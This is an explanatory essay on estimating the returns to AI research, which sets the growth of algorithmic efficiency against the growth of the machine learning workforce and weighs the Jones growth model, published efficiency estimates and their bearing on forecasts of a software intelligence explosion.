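# Comparing the growth of the machine learning workforce with the rate of algorithmic progress

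## What is being compared, and what is the comparison for?

AI models improve for two broad reasons: developers train them on more and better hardware, and researchers find ways to get more out of the hardware they already have. The second is called algorithmic progress. It has been fast, and so has the growth of the workforce behind it. Comparing the two is a way to estimate how many times the efficiency of algorithms doubles when the number of researchers doubles.

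The comparison gives an estimate of what economists call the returns to research, or *r*. If *r* is 1, doubling the research doubles efficiency. If it is 2, efficiency quadruples, and if it is 0.5, efficiency rises by only about 41%. The definition assumes that efficiency and research input both grow steadily. The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, which gives the growth-rate ratio. For example, if efficiency grows by 60% a year and research input grows by 40%, the ratio is 1.5.

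The division is easy. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to put above and below the line.

### The quantities

The numerator is algorithmic efficiency, usually written *A*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in the run that produces a model. If a laboratory once needed 100 units of training compute to reach some test score and now needs 25, *A* has doubled twice. The paper's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text had fallen by a factor of 700, so by this measure *A* rose 700-fold in seven years.

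The word "algorithmic" is a little too narrow for what the figure measures. *AI software progress*, a running collection of measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, also counts better data and training techniques. The figure includes anything that lets a model reach the same capabilities with less computation.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 software being worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of unchanged size would then have ten times as much effective compute in 2025 as in 2020. This framework treats doubling algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to doubling training compute. That simplifies calculations, but it is an assumption, since some improvements may save a great deal of compute in a huge training run and very little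 in a small one.

Laboratories also use compute outside the final training run. A team with an idea for a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, will probably try it on a few dozen small models before risking it on a large one. These trial runs use experimental compute. Running a finished model uses inference compute, whether it is answering a customer's question or writing code for the team's next experiment.

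The denominator is some measure of research. The narrow choice is research labor, the human work that goes into improving algorithms, which can be measured by counting employees, counting people who publish papers, or dividing spending by wages. The broad choice is research effort, which also includes experimental compute and the work that AI systems do. If a laboratory keeps its staff at 100 but doubles the computers it uses for experiments, its research labor stays the same and its research effort grows. If its algorithms then improve faster, someone who counts only staff will conclude that the 100 people became more productive.

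### Growth in doublings and logarithms

Percentage increases work badly for comparing quantities that grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency and the machine learning workforce, because the ratio between them depends on the length of the period. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the workforce doubles. Over one year they grow by 200% and 100%, a ratio of 2. Over two years efficiency reaches nine times its starting level and the workforce four times, so they grow by 800% and 300%, a ratio of about 2.7. A sensible measure should give the same answer for both periods, since the yearly growth rates are the same.

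Logarithms fix this. The logarithmic growth rate is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, divided by the number of years:

$$g = \frac{\ln(A_{\text{end}}/A_{\text{start}})}{\text{years}}$$

Tripling each year is then ln 3, or about 1.10, and doubling each year is ln 2, or about 0.69. Their ratio is 1.58 over any period. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.58 times for each doubling of the workforce, which is the quantity the original question was about.

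Dividing 0.69 by a logarithmic growth rate gives the doubling time. The natural logarithm of GPT-2's factor of 700 is 6.55, or 0.94 a year over seven years, so *A* grew about 2.5-fold annually and doubled roughly every nine months. A logarithmic rate of 1.10 means a tripling, though it is easily misread as a rise of 110%. For slow growth, logarithmic and percentage rates hardly differ (5% a year is 4.9% in logarithms), so economists' figures can be used in the same division nearly unchanged.

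### From economic growth to AI

The method comes from a puzzle about whole economies. According to the leading theories of the early 1990s, new ideas drove economic growth, and the growth rate was proportional to the total amount of research. Doubling the number of researchers should therefore make the economy grow twice as fast from then on. Since the number of researchers grows with the population, the growth rate itself should have been rising exponentially. But the number of scientists and engineers doing R&D in the United States had risen more than fivefold since the early 1950s, with no matching rise in the growth rate.

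Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that evidence from industrialized countries contradicted the older theories' prediction, and proposed a modified model that fits the evidence. The modified model lets past discoveries make the next one easier or harder to find, through an equation now known as the Jones law of motion. In the older theories, a constant number of researchers keeps productivity rising by the same percentage every year. In the Jones model, that percentage shrinks unless the number of researchers keeps growing, and the long-run growth rate of ideas is proportional to the growth rate of the number of researchers. This proportionality is the reason to divide one growth rate by the other. Under the older theories, the natural comparison would have been between the growth of productivity and the *number* of researchers.

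Several economists proposed a rival explanation, which Jones (1998) recounts in *Growth*. They suggested that a larger economy makes a larger variety of products, so researchers spread out and the effort behind each product stays about the same. If so, ideas need not be getting harder to find. National totals cannot easily show whether this explanation is right because they combine all products, so it helps to look at one product at a time.

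*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) does this for a range of industries, products and firms, as well as for the American economy as a whole. It splits growth into the effective number of researchers and the productivity of each, and finds that the number has risen substantially while productivity has fallen sharply. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping that doubling on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Dilution does not explain much of this increase, since the extra researchers were all working on chips.

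For the whole economy, the output is total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives averages computed from Bloom and colleagues' data. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%. At those rates, research input rose nearly thirtyfold over the 66 years, while productivity rose about 2.5-fold. The ratio of productivity growth to research growth is 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues reached by a slightly different method. At 0.27, doubling the country's research raises productivity by about 21%, and doubling productivity takes roughly thirteen times the research.

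These numbers are less reliable than their decimals suggest. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing national investment in intellectual property by an estimate of researchers' wages, for which they used the average earnings of men with four or more years of college. A graduate in 1949 may not represent the same amount of research as a graduate in 2015, and when Erdil and colleagues retested the series, they found only weak statistical evidence that this input drives productivity at all. Bloom and colleagues also wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, for which a good historical series exists, but they could not work out whose research to count because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall. AI has a similar problem, since a better training method may draw on the work of people who never worked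 on training methods.

Davidson carried the approach over to AI. The 2023 report asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, and it credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas. To answer, Davidson needed to know how fast software would improve as investment rose, and so fitted a growth model of the Jones type to past spending on software research. The result was that each doubling of cumulative spending brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. (Cumulative spending means everything spent to date. Under steady exponential growth it rises at the same rate as annual spending, so the distinction matters mainly when budgets suddenly jump.)

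This 1.25 depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. Davidson assumed that software for training the most general AI systems doubles in efficiency every 2.5 years, or 0.28 a year in logarithms. With a ratio of 1.25, that implies spending growth of about 0.22 a year. But according to the report, most measurements in particular fields showed doubling times of one to two years, and Davidson picked the slower figure to be conservative. A doubling time of one year with the same spending growth would have put the returns at about 3.1. Davidson also called the spending estimate "shaky". Erdil and colleagues cite the report as an example of dividing growth rates, which they call the naive method and recommend for back-of-the-envelope work, and that seems a fair description of how the 1.25 was reached.

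### Why forecasters want the number

In an ordinary industry, a government or company can use the returns to research to estimate what it gains by hiring more scientists. In AI, these returns have a second use, because AI systems may end up doing the research that improves them.

Suppose AI systems can do everything that human algorithm researchers now do, and the stock of computer chips stays fixed. The systems find an improvement that lets the same chips do twice as much useful AI work. Their laboratory can now run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number at twice the speed, to look for the next improvement. But that improvement is harder to find, because the easy discoveries have already been made. Whether the added research capacity is enough to offset the added difficulty depends on *r*. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the forecaster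 Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom", in which each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and "fizzle", in which each takes longer. In the simplest version of the model, the dividing line is an *r* of 1. The figure for the American economy is well below 1, and Davidson's figure for software is slightly above it.

A foom that occurs without growth in human labor or hardware is a self-sustaining acceleration, which other writers call a software intelligence explosion or a software-only singularity. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that this does not follow, because fully automated research could still fizzle if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. Good's argument needs a premise about the returns to research,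 which he did not supply.

Forecasters disagree about whether feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns and speed progress up significantly. Eth and Davidson think the evidence suggests it could (*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). Epoch AI found in 2024 that returns in software were high enough to keep the possibility open, but did not consider the data strong evidence for it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

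All of them use the effect of adding human researchers to predict the effect of adding AI systems, because until very recently people did nearly all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues make this step explicit. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity of research effort and assume that only the total matters for progress, which lets them use data on human inputs to predict the effect of AI inputs. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, but it could fail because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments, while the thought experiment holds the stock of chips fixed. Epoch AI warns that if better software does little to reduce the computation that experiments require, the simple model will overstate the case for an acceleration.

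## How does dividing two growth rates measure the returns to research?

Dividing the two growth rates gives the returns to research only if efficiency responds to research in a particular way. The Jones law of motion puts that response into an equation:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency *A*, which is its yearly increase, *dA/dt*, divided by its current level. On the right side, *I* is research effort per year, whichever inputs that includes, and three constants determine how much growth the effort produces.

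The constant θ (theta) only sets the scale, so counting researchers in thousands instead of individually would change θ and nothing else.

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas get to find as efficiency rises. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve. A team that raises efficiency by 40% a year will raise it by only 20% a year once efficiency has doubled, and by 10% a year once it has doubled again. If β is 0.5, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 29%. If β is 0, ideas don't get harder to find, which was the assumption in older growth theories.

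"Harder" refers here to percentage improvements. Bloom and colleagues admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper. With β at 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to *A* every year, and only the percentage shrinks. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives a second version of the law that separates the two meanings, with an exponent φ equal to 1 − β:

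$$\frac{dA}{dt} = I^{\lambda} A^{\varphi}$$

When φ is positive, past discoveries increase the absolute gain from a given amount of research effort, and when φ is negative, they reduce it. For the American economy β is about 3, so φ is about −2 and the same effort now produces smaller absolute gains. For Moore's law β is only about 0.2, so the same effort added more components to a chip in 2010 than in 1971, though the percentage increase was smaller.

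The exponent λ (lambda) represents the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast at that moment, and if λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast. The speed may not double because two teams can unknowingly work on the same idea at the same time, which economists call "stepping on toes". Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found this effect fairly strong. Jones's model also allows a λ above 1, where researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.

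Economists call λ an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The Jones law treats λ and β as constants. Cunningham and colleagues build on the same model but drop that assumption, which seems wise for long forecasts. If there is a limit to how efficient algorithms can get, β must rise at some point before algorithms reach it, and returns estimated from past data will then be too high.

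### From the law to the ratio

The derivation needs one further assumption, that the field is on a balanced growth path, where efficiency and research effort both grow at constant rates. Call the rates $g_A$ and $g_I$. The left side of the law is then the constant $g_A$, so the right side must be constant too. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\ln g_A = \ln\theta - \beta \ln A + \lambda \ln I$$

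Over one year, $\ln g_A$ and $\ln\theta$ do not change at all, while $\ln A$ rises by $g_A$ and $\ln I$ rises by $g_I$. The changes on the right must therefore add up to zero:

$$0 = -\beta g_A + \lambda g_I \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda g_I = \beta g_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

Suppose efficiency grows by 60% a year in logarithmic terms and effort by 40%, with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.75. Each year, ideas become harder to find, which lowers efficiency's growth rate by 0.5 × 60% = 30%, while the additional effort raises it by 0.75 × 40% = 30%. These effects cancel, so efficiency grows by 60% again the next year. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is 60%/40% = 1.5, which equals λ/β.

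As long as β is positive and effort grows steadily, a field will drift toward this balance. If efficiency grows faster than the balanced rate, ideas get harder to find more quickly than the added effort can offset, and growth slows. If efficiency grows more slowly than that, the added effort more than offsets the rising difficulty, and growth picks up.

The formula also shows that research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues define as percentage growth per researcher, can fall quickly even when the returns to research are high. In their data, it fell by 6.8% a year in semiconductors and by 5.3% a year in the American economy as a whole. The density of components on a chip was growing by 35% a year, so with λ set to 1, semiconductors have a β of about 0.2 and an *r* of about 5, compared with an *r* of roughly 0.3 for the whole economy. Research productivity in semiconductors fell quickly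 because the number of researchers rose quickly. In machine learning, too, a steep fall in progress per researcher would be compatible with high returns.

### Why λ and β stay hidden

Dividing the two growth rates gives only the ratio λ/β, not the separate values of λ and β. A field with a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5 has an *r* of 2, and so does a field with a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.25. If effort grows by 20% a year in both fields, efficiency grows by 40% a year in both, and we couldn't distinguish the fields however much data we had from those two paths.

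As a robustness check, Bloom and colleagues recalculated their results with λ at 0.75 instead of 1, which reduced the yearly fall in chip research productivity from 6.8% to 5.1%. Dividing by the 35% growth in chip density, this lowers β from 0.19 to 0.15. Because λ and β fall by the same proportion, *r* is still about 5.

Real series deviate from their trends, and those deviations might help separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues calculated that they help little with the American data. Productivity and research input have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of observations provide about as much information for separating the two parameters as three years would.

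A forecaster may need only λ/β to predict the effects of gradual changes in effort, but needs more than that for sudden ones. Suppose effort in both of the imaginary fields jumps tenfold overnight, then goes back to growing by 20% a year. Efficiency at first grows ten times as fast as before in the field with a λ of 1, but only about three times as fast in the field with a λ of 0.5. Both fields end up with algorithms 100 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, but the field with the lower λ takes much longer to get there. Automating research could produce such a jump, and a forecaster who knew *r* exactly still could not work out from it how long the resulting gains would take.

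### When growth is not balanced

The balanced-growth assumption is easy to forget because the division works just as smoothly without it. A young field shows how far off the answer can be. Let λ, β and θ all be 1, so that the true *r* is 1 and the law reduces to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = I$$

Each unit of effort adds one unit of efficiency. Efficiency and effort both start at 1, and effort grows by 10% a year in logarithmic terms. Efficiency after *t* years is then $10e^{0.1t} - 9$, and someone who divides the growth rates gets a different answer in each period:

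| Period | Efficiency at start | Efficiency at end | Yearly growth of efficiency (log) | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 5 | 1 | 7.5 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Years 5 to 10 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 18% | 1.8 |
| Years 10 to 15 | 18.2 | 35.8 | 14% | 1.4 |
| Years 30 to 35 | 192 | 322 | 10.4% | 1.04 |

In the first five years, effort rises by 65% and efficiency rises 7.5-fold. If the team had stayed at its original size, efficiency would still have reached 6, because people would have kept working on a problem where little had been done. Dividing the growth rates attributes the whole gain to hiring, even though most of it would have happened without hiring.

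A field with this much effort would have started with an efficiency of 10 if it had been on its balanced path. This field starts 90% below that, and the shortfall halves about every seven years, so the ratio stays noticeably too high for a decade or two.

The ratio can also underestimate *r*. Suppose a field has long been on the balanced path with 10 units of effort and an efficiency of 100, and then loses nine-tenths of its researchers. If effort then grows by 10% a year, efficiency rises only to about 106 in five years, and the ratio is 0.13 even though the true *r* is still 1.

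A general rule follows from the law. Without the assumption that $g_A$ is constant, the same steps as before give

$$\frac{g_A}{g_I} = r - \frac{1}{\beta g_I}\,\frac{d\ln g_A}{dt}$$

While effort is growing, the ratio is too high if efficiency growth is slowing down and too low if it is speeding up. This would be a useful check on AI estimates, but as Erdil and colleagues point out, studies of software often report only the total improvement over a decade or two. That gives the average growth rate but doesn't show whether growth was slowing down or speeding up. Their chess data are much more detailed. For chess, dividing the growth rates gives 2.4, while fitting the law itself gives about 0.8.

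The method does not strictly require constant growth. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio also approaches the right answer if effort never falls and λ is very large, because the most recent effort then outweighs all earlier effort. This helps little in AI research, where a parallelization penalty would put λ below 1.

Growth can also stay steady for a long time without being sustainable. American income per person has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, but Jones attributes only about a fifth of the growth since 1950 to a growing population, which is the only lasting source of growth in this model. The rest came from rising education, better use of people and resources, and a growing share of the world's population doing research, none of which can keep increasing forever. Machine learning has likewise expanded by drawing people from other fields. Even if the ratio correctly describes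 the period of expansion, headcount growth has to slow eventually.

### Counting cumulative effort

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organization Forethought, instead use cumulative research effort, and define *r* as the number of times software doubles when that effort doubles. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain the choice. The current level of a technology reflects everything people have put into it so far, so doubling the workforce overnight does not double the technology overnight.

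The Jones law supports this reasoning when there is no parallelization penalty. With λ at 1, multiplying both sides by $A^{\beta}$ and adding up over time gives

$$A_{\text{end}}^{\beta} = A_{\text{start}}^{\beta} + \beta\theta S$$

Here *S* is the total effort between the two dates. If the count starts when efficiency was negligible, $A^{\beta}$ is proportional to cumulative effort. Each doubling of cumulative effort then produces *r* = 1/β doublings of efficiency, even if neither effort nor efficiency grows steadily.

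In the young field, the initial efficiency of 1 stands for one unit of earlier work. If the analyst includes that unit, cumulative effort equals efficiency in every year and the ratio is exactly 1 in every period. If the analyst leaves it out and starts counting at year 0, the ratio for years 1 to 5 is 0.71. The estimate therefore depends on how completely early work is counted. Erdil and colleagues doubt that many fields have followed a single law back to zero efficiency. They suggest starting from a date when $A^{\beta}$ was far lower than it is now, but it is hard to tell which dates qualify without already knowing β.

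After a long period of steady growth, annual and cumulative research effort grow at about the same rate. Eth and Davidson rely on this in a rough estimate for algorithms in general. They divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an *r* of around 4. The 7% is growth in annual figures, although the definition calls for cumulative effort. The substitution is valid if growth had been steady for long enough, but they still advise readers to be especially cautious about the result.

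The two versions give different answers during a hiring surge. Suppose effort has grown by 10% a year for so long that cumulative effort equals ten years of work at the current rate, and that headcount then doubles every year for three years. Annual effort doubles three times, but cumulative effort doubles almost exactly once because the large new cohorts have not been working for long. If λ and β are both 1, efficiency also doubles once. Using annual effort therefore gives returns of a third, while using cumulative effort gives the correct answer of 1. In a hiring freeze, cumulative effort and efficiency keep rising but annual effort does not grow, so the annual version would require dividing by zero.

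Cumulative effort can still mismeasure the returns when there is a parallelization penalty. Adding up person-years treats 200 people working for one year as equal to 100 people working for two, but with the penalty, the 200 people get less done. If λ and β are both 0.5 in the surge example, the true *r* is still 1, but efficiency rises by only about 60% over the three years. The cumulative version then gives 0.67, which is a third too low but still closer than the annual version's 0.23.

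The evidence for the cumulative version is mostly indirect. Eth and Davidson point to experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. This pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. But experience curves describe production, and much of the effect may come from workers and firms improving through practice, so they are weak evidence about research. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this difference, and they consider a mistaken assumption in the formula one of the likelier ways their analysis could be overturned.

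Machine learning is a fairly young field that has been through a hiring boom. Its youth tends to make the annual ratio too high, while the boom tends to make it too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

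## How fast has algorithmic efficiency grown, and what do the figures measure?

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform and how much compute was used to train them, because it cannot be observed directly. One method is to track how the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance changes over time. Another is to fit a statistical model that predicts performance from compute and data, and treat any improvement that these inputs do not explain as algorithmic progress.

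*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Some of that gap is ordinary uncertainty, but much of it arises because the estimates measure different things.

### Fixing a level of performance

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet labeled photographs so well that it set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later networks needed to match it. They trained a series of later designs, mostly from public code, until each could name the right object within five guesses 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a standard test. They calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and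 the number of passes through it.

EfficientNet, a 2019 model, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training data and used half as much computation per pass. Over the seven years between the two models, efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

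Hernandez and Brown ran most of the training themselves, so they knew how much compute it used, but small choices still affected their results. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Changing the learning rate schedule, which controls how the size of a network's adjustments shrinks during training, often raised the measured efficiency of newer designs by a factor of two to four.

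The measured rate also depends on the task. In 2017, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 system at English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months. Hernandez and Brown picked tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where people agreed that progress had been large, so their rates are probably above the average for AI.

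Then there is the level of performance itself. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how quickly the compute requirement falls for different levels of accuracy on ImageNet, this time allowing the network only one guess:

| Accuracy required | Months for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

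Taken literally, the bottom row means that the required compute falls about 250,000-fold in a year. Early designs could reach an easy target with more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. But if a target is hard, an early design may be unable to reach it with almost any amount of compute, and the first design that does reach it appears to bring an enormous reduction in required compute.

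Hernandez and Brown recognized this problem. They argued that most progress happens before anyone first reaches a capability, when their method cannot measure it, which would make 44-fold a large underestimate. For example, scaling up a 2013 game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They may well be right, but the claim is unlikely to be tested because that would require running the old system at that scale.

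### Progress as a remainder

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided having to pick a single accuracy target by fitting a statistical model to published ImageNet results for about a hundred networks. They modeled accuracy as a function of compute, the number of training images, and the year. If waiting a year improves accuracy as much as doubling the compute does, efficiency has doubled in that year. They found that efficiency doubled every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

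Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. Their measure of performance was the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with results on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. Simplified a little, their equation is

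$$L = \frac{a}{(N e^{nt})^{p}} + \frac{b}{(D e^{dt})^{q}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and *t* is time in years. Without the exponential terms, the equation is a standard scaling law, in which a bigger model and more text each reduce the loss. The exponential terms represent better algorithms, which make each parameter more effective at a yearly rate *n* and each word more effective at a yearly rate *d*. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate *n* + *d*.

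The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 2.7 a year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appears to rely on this interval when it puts progress at 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

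The interval is probably too narrow. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, it widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, and the conference version of the paper gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. They caution that developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Simply extrapolating their central rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they did not observe a gain that large anywhere in their data.

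*n* and *d* are the growth left over after the equation accounts for size and text, since the data don't record either one directly. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the Solow residual, the economic growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labor and capital. Any mistake about the inputs therefore distorts the estimates of *n* and *d*.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure performance by a model's time horizon, a statistic from the evaluation nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. They then compute

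$$g_A = \frac{g_Y}{\gamma} - g_C$$

where $g_Y$ is the growth rate of the time horizon, $g_C$ is the growth rate of training compute, and γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute. To estimate γ, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since the models in a family share the same algorithms. It came out at about 0.45.

Round numbers close to theirs show how errors in the inputs change the efficiency estimate. If a horizon doubles every seven months, its natural logarithm rises by 1.19 a year. Dividing by a γ of 0.454 gives 2.62, so effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold, efficiency accounts for the remaining 3.4-fold. But efficiency grew only 2.7-fold if training compute grew fivefold, and 4.6-fold if it grew threefold. With fourfold compute growth, lowering γ to 0.40 raises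 the efficiency estimate from 3.4-fold to 4.9-fold.

Someone who counts only half of the compute every year will still get its growth right, but the estimate will be wrong if the uncounted share changes. If outsiders miss none of the compute at first and half of it two years later, efficiency will seem to grow by an extra factor of 1.4 in each of those years.

In the February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI concedes that one of Ho's own papers treated all developers as having equally good software at any given date, though some have better algorithms and data than others. If the developers with the most compute also have the best software, the fit attributes the gains from both to compute and understates algorithmic progress, but it overstates progress if smaller developers have had to become more efficient. Whitfill argued that the true growth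 rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Estimates for recent models

Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year (1.27 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. They advise caution because they estimated γ from only two families of models.

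Ho's 2026 best guess is much higher, at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. It is a judgment based on several estimates, and Ho jokes that it might change from day to day. One of its sources is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with Ho as lead author, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Ho's essay reports that this paper's methods give sixfold, tenfold or 20-fold a year.

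The 60-fold figure comes from Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach fixed levels of performance had fallen, using a combined test score from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each level, Scher drew a line through the successive models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The average slope, with subjective weights, was 60-fold a year. The median slope was only 16-fold, and in the LessWrong discussion of the estimate Scher preferred the median because outliers affect it less. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

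| Source | Performance measure | Growth per year | Growth rate (log) | Interval (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet-level image labeling | 1.7× | 0.54 | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image labeling, fitted model | 2.5× | 0.93 | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction of text | 2.7× | 0.99 | 1.8–6.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 1.27 | 1.9–37× |
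| Ho's essay | Overall judgment | 10× | 2.3 | 2–50× (80%) |
| MIRI | Combined test score, weighted mean | 60× | 4.1 | 2–200× (80%, around a guess of 20×) |

The disagreement affects the returns to research less than the third column suggests, because the growth-rate ratio, *r*, uses logarithms. Replacing threefold growth with tenfold growth would roughly double *r*, and replacing it with 60-fold growth, which is 20 times as large, would multiply *r* by 3.7.

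One reason for the spread is post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. It teaches the model to follow instructions, for instance, or to work through a problem before answering. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only text prediction and leaves post-training out. Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the approach does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, for which developers can tune their models. These gains can be large. According to Ho's essay, early reasoning models, which write out their thinking, brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests.

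Another reason, suggested by Scher's term "catch-up", is that reproducing a competitor's result is easier than achieving it first, partly because the follower can train on the leader's outputs. Ho notes that such imitation lowers the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not let the same compute reach a new one. Catch-up could therefore be fast even if progress at the frontier is much slower. Hernandez and Brown, by contrast, expected efficiency to improve fastest before a capability first appears. None of the estimates in the table shows which effect is larger.

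Comparing two models provides a rough check. gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored substantially higher on a broad multiple-choice exam. From this, Ho calculates an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year, closer to the older estimates than to tenfold.

Some recent evidence is harder to reconcile with any of the fast rates. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers typically reach with a given amount of compute for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They fitted these limits to earlier models and tested them on later ones. On four of six benchmarks the old limits still described the newer models well, while in mathematics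 the limit kept rising. If efficiency had been tripling every year for all skills, newer models should have exceeded the old limits on most of the tests. Scores near their maximum could hide some progress because they have little room to rise. Still, the result suggests that the rate differs greatly between skills, which a single figure for all of AI doesn't show.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

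GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two models have fairly similar designs, and Ho finds it hard to believe that design changes alone could explain such a large gain.

Better training data may explain a good part of algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic" is the wrong word for much of the recent progress. Millidge writes that only a handful of new algorithms from the past few years had a massive effect. The main one, training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, itself depends on good problems. Meanwhile, developers replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and, increasingly, with text written by other models. Ho adds that developers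 spend billions of dollars on data, and that the data vendor Surge AI had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

The usual methods cannot test this claim. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that when a model needs less text to reach a given loss, their equation does not show whether the text got better or the algorithm learned more from it.

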